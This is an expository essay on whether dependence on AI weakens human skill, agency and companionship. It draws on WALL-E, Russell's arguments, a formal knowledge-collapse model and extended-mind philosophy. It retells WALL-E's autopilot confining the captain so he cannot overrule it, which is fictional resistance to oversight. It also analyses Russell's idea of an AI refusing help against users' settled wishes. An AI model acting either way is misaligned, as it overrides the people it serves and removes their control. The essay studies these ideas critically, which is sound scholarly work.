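# Human enfeeblement through dependence on technology, and whether AI could make people wiser and more connected

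## What enfeeblement means, and what the alternative would be

Human enfeeblement is the loss of skills, judgement and control that may follow when people leave more and more of their tasks to machines. Even machines that do exactly what people ask could leave them less able to run their own lives and societies. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human survival, treats enfeeblement as a distinct type of risk and defines it as people growing physically or mentally weaker through "assistance or interference from AI systems". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a well-known case for taking this risk seriously. The hoped-for alternative is that AI could sharpen people's judgement, bring them closer together and leave them happier with their lives.

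Writers on AI risk often illustrate enfeeblement with the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both do. The film is set in 2805, when people live on starships because rubbish has made the Earth uninhabitable. One starship, the *Axiom*, left about 700 years earlier, when the company behind the evacuation still planned to bring everyone home within five years.

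Robots do all the work on board. The passengers ride in hovering chairs with a screen in front of each face, and they do not talk to the people beside them. *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (Ghaffar, 2022) points out that they have become so heavy and weak that a passenger who falls out of a chair cannot get back in. The ship has a human captain, whose job is to check and recheck the ship's status with the autopilot, Auto. According to Pixar, Auto has flown the ship for the whole 700 years.

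Then a probe comes back from Earth with a living plant, which means people could go home. Auto stops them because in 2110 the head of the company concluded that the planet was past saving and ordered the autopilots never to return. The crew doesn't know about the order. When the captain tries to overrule it, Auto confines him to his quarters. He escapes with a trick, gets up from his chair, switches the ship to manual control and turns Auto off, and the *Axiom* flies home.

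The children's film *WALL-E* is useful here because it combines several kinds of decline that can happen separately in real life. It is fiction, so it isn't evidence about real people. Its director, Andrew Stanton, says in CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton* that he had no political or ecological message and built everything around the love story.

### Four possible losses

The most obvious loss is skill. The passengers cannot walk properly and know almost nothing about the planet their ancestors came from. Most writing on enfeeblement is about loss of skill, which is also the easiest loss to track. *ARCHES* recommends agreeing on measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health, so that people would notice a widespread decline when it began. These measures are sensible, but a population could score well on all of them and still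 have no say in anything important.

That would be a loss of agency, the power to make decisions and have them take effect. The captain has the rank and, by the end, a firm opinion, but for a while neither affects where the ship goes. Auto acts without malice, carrying out a human order that seemed reasonable to the man who gave it, but the living have no way to change that order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and authority, and that the existential worry begins when they permanently lose those means. On this view, a passenger who cannot fly the ship has lost little as long as someone aboard can order a new course and the ship turns, an arrangement airline passengers accept every day.

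Skill and agency are still connected, though. The captain could overrule Auto only after he had watched recordings of Earth and understood what the plant meant, and he won only because he managed to stand up. Much of the disagreement about enfeeblement is over how much skill a population needs to keep its agency. People who agree on every fact about fading skills can still give very different answers.

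People can lose human company while keeping their skills and agency. Two of the passengers, John and Mary, float about on the same deck but notice each other only when WALL-E's arrival disrupts their routine. Stanton had ordinary life in mind, because he thinks people use habits and phones to avoid the mess of dealing with whoever is next to them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) lists social care among the abilities people may lose, alongside critical thinking and decision-making. But someone who works alone with a chatbot all day might see nobody and still be sharper than ever and in full charge of their affairs.

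The last possible loss is satisfaction, but the passengers still seem satisfied. TNW's *A beginner’s guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) says they "sure do look happy".

The passengers' contentment doesn't settle whether something has gone wrong, because they have nothing to compare their lives with. John and Mary were presumably content the day before they met, and would have said so. The passengers' comfort also depends on a machine that none of them can check or repair, and their mood doesn't reflect that dependence. Someone who believes that a life goes well when it feels good from the inside could still say that nothing has gone wrong, at least until the ship breaks down. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) argues that the deepest loss would be the capacity to care about things at all. If that is right, contentment is almost worthless as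 evidence, because people who had stopped caring would not miss what they had stopped caring about. The captain makes a related objection when Auto assures him that he will survive on the *Axiom*. He answers, "I don't want to survive. I want to live" (dialogue from IMDb's *WALL·E* page).

A critic who treats every report of happiness as another symptom of enfeeblement makes the theory impossible to refute. Researchers can avoid this by measuring skill, agency and companionship directly and counting satisfaction as a fourth result. If people were content and the other three had not declined, it would be unreasonable to insist that something was wrong.

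### Terms for what happens to a skill

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review of the psychology, gives two everyday examples: tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. People do this constantly, and the definition doesn't imply harm. Writing a shopping list counts as offloading whether or not it weakens the person's memory.

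Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that required it. A taxi driver who used to know the city but gets lost without satellite navigation after ten years of using it has been deskilled. (Economists also use the word for an industry that replaces skilled jobs with jobs almost anyone can do, which can happen without any individual getting worse at anything.) Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. The taxi driver's daughter, who has had navigation on her phone since her first trip alone, may never learn the city at all. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on doctors and AI, adds mis-skilling, in which people absorb a machine's mistakes and reason badly afterwards.

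Never-skilling is the harder of these to detect. The driver may well feel the loss, because he can remember finding his way without help. His daughter has no such memory, so her loss can be seen only by comparing her with people her age who learned to find their way without a phone.

Whether a tool has such effects depends partly on how it changes the value of a person's own effort. A tool is a substitute if it lowers that value and a complement if it raises it. If an hour spent learning the streets saves a driver ten minutes a week without navigation but only one minute a week with it, navigation is a substitute for knowing the streets. Fewer drivers will then learn them, because learning them is less worthwhile. A good dictionary is a complement for someone learning French, because they learn more from each hour of study with it than without it.

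The same AI system can be a substitute or a complement. A chatbot that writes a student's essay is a substitute for learning to write. If the student writes a draft and asks which paragraph is weakest, the chatbot may be a complement. Rousse would apply much the same test, asking whether a system supports or replaces the user's own effort to put a concern into words. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals might keep AI away from medical trainees until they have basic competence, so that it can act as a scaffold, which is help that supports a learner's own attempt and is withdrawn as the skill grows.

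### Performance with the tool and without it

So the question of whether someone is getting better or worse can have two correct answers. Suppose a bookkeeper, Ana, starts using an AI tool that looks for mistakes in accounts. Her employer tests her on accounts with 100 planted errors at the start and again a year later, each time with and without the tool.

| Errors found out of 100 | Without the tool | With the tool |
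|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 85 |
| A year later | 60 | 92 |

Her daily work with the tool improves from 85 to 92, while her unaided performance falls from 70 to 60. No amount of data on her daily work would reveal that fall, because measuring it requires taking the tool away. The gap between the two, a rough measure of how much she now depends on the tool, has grown from 15 errors to 32.

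On average, Ana's employer is still better off with the tool. If it is missing on a share *p* of working days, she finds an average of 92 − 32*p* errors a day. That drops below the 70 she used to find alone only when *p* is above 0.69, so the tool would have to fail on more than two days in three. People who aren't worried about deskilling usually have a calculation like this in mind. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that the tool fails for every bookkeeper on the same day. It also leaves out the days when the tool works but makes mistakes, which Ana is supposed to catch and is now less able to. And the number of errors she finds without the tool could fall below 60.

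The table doesn't show what Ana would have scored after a year if she had never had the tool. Practice might have raised her score to 75, in which case the tool has lowered her unaided score by 15 errors rather than 10. Or she might have got bored and slipped to 60 anyway, in which case the tool made no difference to it. We can only find out by comparing her with similar bookkeepers who didn't have the tool.

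How a tester takes the tool away also matters. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), a review of memory research, reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. This is probably not deskilling, because someone who leaves a shopping list at home never tried to memorise it, and with a minute's warning could have done so as well as ever. To test fairly for lost ability, testers therefore need to warn people that they will be on their own and give them a fresh problem. Removing the tool suddenly measures how badly things go in an outage, which is also worth knowing.

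### The alternative as three claims

The hope that AI will make people wiser and more connected is too vague to disprove unless someone specifies what evidence would count against it. Researchers can divide it into three testable claims.

1. AI improves people's judgement. People who use it choose better than similar people who do not, in what they aim for as well as in how they go about it, and they have a better sense of what they do not know. If all of the gain vanishes when the AI is off, then the person and the machine together judge better, and the person does not.
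2. AI strengthens people's ties to other people. Users see more of their friends and family, or have more people they can confide in. Time with a companion chatbot, an AI system that people use mainly for conversation, friendship or romance, does not count towards this, however pleasant it is. It counts against the claim if it takes the place of time with people.
3. AI leaves people more satisfied with their lives. When researchers ask them to rate their lives as a whole, some months after the novelty has worn off, users give higher ratings than similar people without it.

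One of these claims can be true while another is false. A companion chatbot might raise someone's satisfaction while their friendships lapse, which would support the third claim but undermine the second, and would look a little like life on the *Axiom*. All three could also be true of people who are enfeebled in some ways. A person could forget how to do long division and become a wiser voter, and most people would accept that trade. The claims also leave out agency, so they could all come true in a society that could no longer change what its machines do.

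### What each kind of evidence can show

The argument that delegation leads to lost skill, and lost skill to lost agency, has at least two steps, and many people accept the first but doubt the second. An argument like this can show that the sequence is possible and which steps it requires, but not how strong the effect is at each step.

In a randomised trial, researchers give AI to some people and withhold it from others at random, so any later difference between the groups comes from the AI or from chance. Researchers often report the difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If the averages are 65 and 60 and the spread is 10, *d* is 0.5. Trials are the natural way to find the number missing from Ana's table, but they are short and narrow. No one will randomly assign a generation of children to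 grow up with or without AI, and an afternoon of algebra problems reveals little about whether a country could still run its power grid after forty years of automation.

Field records, such as hospital results, cover years of real work with real stakes, but several things change at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a result. The *Axiom* would have the same problem, because its passengers have spent 700 years both in space and served by robots. Stanton took the idea for their bodies from an adviser to NASA who told him about astronauts losing bone when the gravity is wrong, so the passengers might have ended up in chairs even without robots.

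Surveys are the only practical way to find out how lonely or satisfied large numbers of people feel, and they can show how common a habit is, but it is harder to establish causes from them. In a GeekWire essay on what he calls the "WALL-E economy", the software entrepreneur Armon Dadgar lists poor teenage mental health, loneliness and a decline in friendship, grants that correlation is not causation, and then concludes that "it's reasonably safe to admit it's the phones". He may be right, but a lonely teenager also has more reason to pick up a phone, and a survey taken on a single day would produce the same figures either way. Surveying the same people again a year later helps somewhat, because it can show whether the loneliness or the phone use came first.

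## The argument that helpful machines could weaken humanity

The worry that machines could weaken people is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has outlawed advanced machinery because one of its scholars warned that machines were improving so fast that people would end up serving them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) cites this ban as one way to keep dangerous AI out of use, though he hopes people can find a less drastic one.

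E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is closer to the modern worry, because its machine is helpful and meets every human need. As Russell retells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019), people avoid meeting face to face and depend on the Machine more and more while understanding it less and less. Engineering knowledge decays into ritual chants, so nobody can repair the Machine when it begins to deteriorate. Kuno, the main character, sees what is happening and complains that "we cannot make it do our will now".

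### Russell's version

Russell's argument starts from the learning and teaching that have sustained civilisation so far. More than 100 billion people have lived, and he estimates that they have spent about one trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. He doesn't explain how he reached this figure, but the argument would hold equally well if it were half or twice as large.

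People had to spend all this time learning because knowledge was useful only once it was in someone's head. A manual on building bridges is no use until somebody understands it, so each generation has had to learn from the one before. But machines can both store knowledge and act on it. If they can run a civilisation by themselves, people no longer have a practical reason for all that study.

Each person could then reasonably ask why they should spend years learning to do something that a machine already does. If everyone reasons this way, eventually nobody will know how to do it. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting sensibly for themselves use up something they all depend on, as when herders put too many animals on a shared pasture. He expects the loss to be very hard to reverse. He compares people in that future to passengers on a cruise ship that machines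 run forever, and he too mentions *WALL-E*.

Some people would presumably keep learning out of curiosity, but Russell doubts that this would be enough. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says that children who grow up in the wild do not write poetry or study physics, and concludes that scientific curiosity comes from culture rather than nature. He also thinks that people hand out grades and Nobel prizes mostly because learning has been useful, and that this system of rewards might decay very quickly once it isn't. The children are weak evidence that curiosity depends on learning being useful. They grew up without language or teachers, so their case suggests only that curiosity depends on upbringing.

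Russell thinks the remedy has to be cultural, because the machines in his argument already work properly. He wants a movement to teach people to value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence and dependency, and compares it to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He admits that this would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale", and that people might need superintelligent machines to help. That would be awkward, because people who feared that they relied too much on machines would be relying on them for advice about what to want.

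### What later writers add

Russell treats enfeeblement as a disaster in its own right. Andrew Critch and David Krueger add, in *ARCHES*, that it could lead to other disasters. People with worse judgement might mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherited from earlier generations. They would also be more likely to release an AI system without realising how powerful it was, or that its aims were wrong. Critch and Krueger therefore class enfeeblement with reckless development races, as a social condition that makes catastrophe more likely.

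This is why they want societies to monitor people's abilities. They also complain that most research on media and health is observational, which makes it hard to base policy on. Their worry is easier to defend than Russell's, because a moderate decline in ability among the few thousand people who handle the most dangerous technologies could be enough, even if nobody forgets how civilisation works.

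*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement as one of eight "speculative hazards" that contribute to existential risk, meaning a risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Others include weaponisation and deception by AI systems. The paper describes enfeeblement as the gradual loss of know-how when people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself. The main text gives enfeeblement one sentence and no probability, and an appendix discusses the hazards at more length.

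Their general formula for risk is more useful here:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

The formula is meant as a reminder of what matters, not for calculation. Enfeeblement isn't explicitly assigned to any of its terms, but it fits naturally under the ability to cope. If people become less able to cope, every other hazard becomes more serious, much as Critch and Krueger argue.

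Enfeeblement is easy to confuse with a related idea, gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work instead, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

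All of this can happen without anyone becoming less able. If no firm needed a town's superb accountants any more, their threat to strike would worry nobody. In the terms of the previous section, they would have kept their skill but lost much of their agency. Conversely, people who have forgotten how to do almost everything might keep their power for a long time if they own and control the machines.

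The two processes can still reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, possibly years before it does. A student who drops translation because she expects no jobs in it is an early case of never-skilling. Her choice also leaves employers with fewer translators to hire, which makes them more likely to turn to machines.

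Rousse, for whom the deepest loss would be the capacity to care, calls Russell's cultural remedy a helpful start but thinks it mistakes what is most at risk. Caring, as he uses the word, is a set of skills rather than a warm feeling, and it is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business as much as Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs. He describes four of these skills:

- being open to things that turn out to matter, including things one wasn't looking for
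- putting a vague concern into words that other people can act on
- committing oneself to something without a guarantee that it will work out
- making and keeping agreements with other people, and repairing them when they break

People keep these skills only by using them, and a convenient AI system could take away the occasions to use them. Someone whose assistant arranges everything with her friends' assistants never has to ask a favour or apologise for cancelling. Russell could accept this and add social and emotional skills to the knowledge he worries people will lose.

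But Rousse's point makes Russell's remedy harder to carry out. A movement to restore human ability needs people who mind losing it, and if people lose the capacity to care first, nobody will start one. Rousse offers no evidence that this capacity is declining and no way to measure it, so his proposal is best read as a hypothesis about the order in which the losses would come.

### Testing the premises

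Russell's argument is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. Human know-how lasts only if each generation learns it from the one before.
2. Most people learn difficult things because they need them.
3. Machines will remove that need in nearly all important work.
4. Too few people will then learn for other reasons, and neither culture nor the machines will make up the difference.
5. Once people have lost the know-how, they will find it very hard to recover.
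6. People without the know-how cannot stay in charge of their own affairs.

The first premise is close to true by definition if "human know-how" means what living people can do. But the premise doesn't require everyone to learn everything. Hardly anyone today could make a pencil from raw materials, let alone a microchip. Civilisation keeps going because enough people understand each part of it, so anyone making the argument has to show that this number will fall too low in some field that matters.

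The second premise is probably right about the hardest subjects. Many people learn the guitar for pleasure, but far fewer would get through medical school if they didn't expect to treat patients.

The third premise is a forecast. Machines that take over only part of a job can make the rest more valuable, which gives people more reason to learn it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines in this respect. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves someone to decide which sum to do, whereas AI systems can increasingly make that decision too. Russell's conclusion follows only if AI systems end up making nearly all such decisions. Until then, the premise holds for only some occupations.

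The fourth premise is where I would expect most readers to part company with Russell.

People still run marathons although cars are faster, and play chess although computers play better. A country needs only enough power grid experts to run the grid by hand and train their successors. It could pay them to learn, as it pays soldiers to train for wars that may never come. But it is less certain that the country would keep paying for decades while the machines worked perfectly and the money had other uses.

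Russell thinks that well-designed AI systems would understand that people want to stay capable, and would insist on leaving them some control and responsibility. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that such a machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, as a parent does when a child is old enough to learn. So an AI that served people's long-term interests would, on the face of it, prevent enfeeblement.

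But people decide which machines to build and buy. In *If We Succeed*, Russell worries that, because exertion is tiring, people will design systems that give a little less weight to humanity's vigour and are a little more helpful. A company whose assistant won't write its customers' letters will lose those customers to a company whose assistant will. Russell also wants machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, and someone who takes the easy option every day gives a machine good evidence that she prefers it. Her preferences may also change, and he leaves open whether the machine should serve her current preferences or those she will have in ten years.

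A machine that refused to help, against its users' settled wishes, would protect their skills by overruling them. Russell himself notes that children cannot switch their parents off. If people can switch the machine off, they can replace it with one that does what they ask, and if they can't, they have already lost their agency. So an AI that served people's long-term interests could do a lot for those who want to stay capable, as a good coach does, but it could not guarantee that a population unwilling to make the effort would stay capable.

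The fifth premise is that lost know-how is hard to recover. People keep better records than ever, but records alone are often not enough. A reader needs some training to follow an advanced textbook, and many skills depend on practice and correction, so books and videos are a poor replacement for a surgeon who can watch a trainee's hands. A machine that can do the work might be a much better teacher. With such a teacher, a determined generation could probably relearn most things.

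While the machines work, they can teach those lessons well, but people have little reason to study. People are most likely to want the lessons after the machines fail, when the machines can no longer teach and hospitals need surgeons within days. Russell's claim that the loss would be hard to reverse is therefore strongest for a sudden breakdown, and weaker for a society that changes its mind while the machines still work. A sensible precaution would be to keep some people in practice and to keep some teaching materials that work without the machines.

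The last premise connects lost skill to lost agency, and Russell says least about it. A defence minister can control an army without being able to drive a tank, but she needs to know what to ask, notice when an answer makes no sense, and have someone independent who can check it. People may therefore most need to keep general skills, such as the critical thinking and decision-making that *When Autonomy Breaks* lists among the abilities at risk. Philosophers who regard a reliable tool as part of its user's mind would even deny that handing work to it is a loss.

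The argument is more convincing as a warning about particular fields than as a prediction that humanity as a whole will forget how to live. It is strongest for fields that few people would study without a practical reason and that no one would have time to relearn if the machines suddenly failed.

### A model in which shared knowledge collapses

Russell's tragedy of the commons is a claim about incentives, which economists can model mathematically. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) do this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper not yet peer reviewed. Their work is purely theoretical, so they can show what follows from their assumptions but not how likely any of it is.

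In their model, making a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how shares and bonds work. Specific knowledge is about one person's circumstances, such as when she will need her savings. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

Effort to learn produces both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Someone who takes a finance course learns about markets and also works out how much risk she can tolerate. She adds a little to what her community knows, which helps the people who come after her. But that contribution is too small to affect her, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to study. In the model, AI is a personal adviser that tells her about her own circumstances, and in the main version it adds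 nothing to general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is high when people's guesses tend to land close to the truth. Write *X* for the precision of general knowledge, *Y* for the precision of a person's specific knowledge, *e* for her effort and *A* for the accuracy of the AI's advice. (The letters here are simpler than theirs.) Then

*Y* = *s* + *be* + *A*

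where *s* is what she would know without trying and *b* is how much she learns per unit of effort. Effort and advice simply add up, so one can replace the other. Her expected payoff is

*U* = *wG*(*X*) + *vG*(*X*)*G*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α

Here *G* is the chance that a guess is close enough to be useful. It rises with precision, but more and more slowly. The weight *w* is the value of general knowledge alone, and *v* is the extra value of having both kinds. The last term subtracts for effort, and because α is greater than 1, each extra unit of effort subtracts more than the one before.

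She stops at the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

*vbG*(*X*)*g*(*Y*) = *e*^(α − 1)

where *g* is the slope of *G*. Better advice raises *Y*, which makes the slope flatter, so she makes less effort. More general knowledge raises the left-hand side, so she makes more. General knowledge is therefore a complement to her effort, and AI advice is a substitute for it.

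The last equation gives general knowledge in the next period:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *cNe*) + *D*

*N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *c* is how much each unit of effort adds, and *D* is how much the world changes between periods. New diseases and new financial products make old knowledge less useful, so a community has to keep learning to keep its useful knowledge from shrinking. If AI advice leads people to put less effort into learning, general knowledge falls, which makes effort less worthwhile, and people reduce it further.

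Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. In the model, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about ε per cent, where ε = 1/(α − 1). When general knowledge is very low, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X*^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than needed effort as knowledge falls, and the remaining knowledge disappears. If ε is below 4, people always do enough to rebuild knowledge from a low level, although more accurate advice still leaves them with less of it in the long run.

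With ε above 4 and moderately accurate advice, a community can end up with either a lot of general knowledge or none, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. More accurate advice lowers the high level of knowledge and raises the tipping point. At some accuracy the two meet, and beyond it general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. A small improvement in AI could therefore cause a sudden drop in what the community eventually knows.

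An ε of 4 means that people would respond strongly, cutting their effort by about a third if the reward for learning fell by 10%. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate ε for any real occupation, and they suggest that it is lower in fields such as medicine, where rules require everyone to train for years. They cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, after people began to ask chatbots instead. This decline fits the first step of the spiral, in which people contribute less, but it doesn't show that the later steps follow.

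### A simplified example

The following example is an illustration and not the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Suppose that a profession has shared knowledge *K*. Each period it loses 10% of *K* as knowledge goes out of date, and it gains (1 − *a*)*K*/(*K* + 4) from its members' work, where *a* is the share of their effort that AI replaces. Knowledge stops changing when the gain equals the loss:

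0.1*K* = (1 − *a*)*K*/(*K* + 4), which gives *K* = 10(1 − *a*) − 4

Without AI, *K* settles at 6. The table shows what happens to a profession that starts there.

| Share of effort that AI replaces (*a*) | *K* after 10 periods | *K* in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 0 |

Replacing 30% of the effort eventually halves the profession's knowledge, and replacing 60% destroys it, even though members still make 40% of their former effort. Knowledge declines slowly. After ten periods it has fallen noticeably in both cases, and an observer could easily miss that it will fall to zero only in the second.

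In this example, the profession recovers if it gives up AI, as long as *K* is above zero. But in the full model with ε above 4, a community whose general knowledge has fallen far enough does not recover even without AI, because too little knowledge remains to make anyone's effort worthwhile. This result is the closest the model comes to Russell's claim that the loss would be hard to reverse.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

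In the model, more accurate advice harms later generations even though nobody makes a mistake. The advice helps everyone who receives it now, but they put in less effort because they can decide well with less, so later generations inherit less general knowledge.

At low accuracy the benefit can outweigh the harm. As the advice improves, the benefit shrinks, because someone whose advice is already nearly perfect has little left to gain. The harm grows, because each further loss of general knowledge hurts more when there is less of it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on how much people initially know about their own circumstances, long-run welfare has a single peak at some finite accuracy. Beyond that peak, welfare falls, either gradually or in a sudden collapse, to the level of people who know nothing, because even perfect knowledge of one's own circumstances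 is useless without general knowledge.

They therefore suggest that a regulator could cap the accuracy of personalised advice at the peak by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first block the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge. This is a little like Russell's machine that won't tie your shoelaces, except that a regulator would require the machine to withhold help.

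The proposal has serious problems outside the model. Giving patients deliberately worse medical advice would harm some of them now for a benefit to people who may not need it. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so the welfare of people who live through the ban does not affect their judgment, however long the ban lasts. The ban also works only if people still have enough knowledge to rebuild without AI.

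The cap would also be hard to set. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. This kind of sudden collapse can happen only if α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator with only a rough idea of α would be unwise to aim for the best accuracy.

The other recommendation, to help people pool what they learn, is much easier to accept. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. A government could pay for open archives, or reward professionals who write up unusual cases, without making anyone's AI worse.

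### How much depends on the assumptions

The most questionable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it themselves, noting that AI systems have proved theorems and found faster ways to multiply matrices. If AI steadily supplies new general knowledge, total collapse becomes impossible, although more accurate advice still reduces what people contribute. The researchers expect AI to be best at producing such knowledge where a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics, so the original worry applies more to fields where checking is slow or expensive.

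The model also assumes that everyone has the same incentives to learn, so everyone cuts back on learning together. In reality, some people are far keener to learn than others, and a few enthusiasts may produce much of what a community knows. People in the model learn only for the practical return, whereas real people also learn out of curiosity, for status or because a licensing board requires it.

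Both objections mean that some effort continues however good the AI becomes. In the simplified example, suppose enthusiasts add 0.1 to *K* every period whatever happens, a sixth of what the whole profession added at the start. With AI replacing 70% of everyone else's effort, *K* then settles at 2 instead of 0. So the objections rule out total collapse, but the profession could still lose two-thirds of its knowledge. Russell would add that the enthusiasm might fade once learning had no use.

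The model also assumes that each person lives for one period and is then replaced by someone new, with no overlap between generations. A real medical student who learns anatomy will use it for forty years, which gives her a private reason, absent from the model, to acquire general knowledge. Older doctors can also teach younger ones and warn them when standards slip. These differences should make a collapse slower and less likely, but the basic problem remains because each doctor's contribution to what all doctors know still mostly benefits other people. Overlap can also hide a decline for a while if experienced doctors keep the results good while their trainees learn less.

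Because the model has no overlapping generations, it also leaves out teaching, which is the centre of Russell's argument. Each new generation in the model inherits all existing general knowledge immediately and without effort, and that knowledge loses value only because the world changes. People spent most of Russell's trillion person-years passing on what somebody already knew, so a model of his worry would have to include the effort of doing that again for every child.

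## The argument that relying on tools need not weaken people

Writing lets people pass on knowledge without teaching each learner in person, yet it drew one of the oldest complaints that a useful tool weakens its users. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the art of writing and promises that it will improve memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who can look things up will stop exercising their memories, and that people who read a lot without a teacher will seem wise without being so.

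He was right that people would memorise less. Greek performers recited long stretches of Homer by heart, and few people who read Homer today could recite a page.

But Thamus didn't foresee what people would do with writing besides remembering. A reader can compare two accounts of a battle and notice that they disagree. An astronomer can use observations from three centuries earlier. So writing replaces memorising but helps with most other kinds of thinking. Thamus's complaint about people who only seem wise holds up better, because it applies to anyone who collects answers without working through them.

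Defenders of new technology like this story because people gained much more from writing than they lost. It shows that a population can lose a skill and be better off. But it is one case, and the next tool might take over something more important than reciting poems.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the bolder claim that some tools become part of their user's mind. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. By the measurements they cite, players take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape in their heads, but only about 300 to choose and press a button that turns it on the screen. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason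 to treat the button differently.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about memory. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he checked his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

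They describe four features of the case that make this plausible:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He trusts it automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point, which is why it is in the notebook.

They aren't sure that the fourth is necessary. To the objection that someone could steal the notebook, they reply that Inga's memory also fails when she is asleep or drunk, and that the information only has to be there when it is normally needed.

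Other philosophers rejected the conclusion early on. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) cites the critics Adams and Aizawa, and Rupert, who dispute where to draw the line between a tool linked to the mind and a part of the mind. Coffee may reliably help a novelist think, but nobody supposes the coffee is part of her mind.

This dispute has limited bearing on enfeeblement, because people can lose a tool even if it is part of their mind. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, then stealing it injures him and forging an entry can change his beliefs. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Ana the bookkeeper would count as better at her job if the tool were part of her mind, but a day without it would go as badly either way.

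People can extend their minds with tools without losing a skill. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) imagine an Inga who knows the address but uses a notebook anyway, and they see no reason why her notebook should be any less a part of her mind than Otto's is of his. Many people who use pen and paper to multiply 777 by 999 could do it in their heads if they had to.

### Whether a chatbot qualifies

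In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their test, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled at using them and trusting of them. Many people now fit that description. Someone who asks a chatbot about everything, on a phone she always carries, meets the first two conditions about as well as Otto does. The fourth is harder to meet, because Otto wrote his notebook himself, while a chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen.

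Clark returned to the question in a 2025 article on generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on compulsive information-seeking with AI, he argues that AI systems can in principle be part of an extended mind. He adds that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", which means being as careful about the thinking they hand to AI as about what they let into their own heads.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto doesn't check his notebook, but people should check a chatbot's answers. Someone who uses a chatbot well is therefore consulting it, as she would an encyclopedia, and only a careless user meets the third condition, automatic trust. The paper prefers to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from Hernández-Orallo and Vold for AI that extends people's abilities without requiring automatic trust. It also warns that extenders can weaken the ability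 they extend, make people dependent and manipulate them.

Clark could reply that trust can be partial. People trust their memory for faces more than their memory for phone numbers, and they could learn which of a chatbot's answers to accept. Osler's view in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) allows for this. She thinks tools are involved in people's thinking to different degrees, depending on factors such as how much the user trusts the tool, how easily they can reach it and how personalised it is. Otto's notebook is heavily involved in his thinking, while a tourist's metro map is involved only a little.

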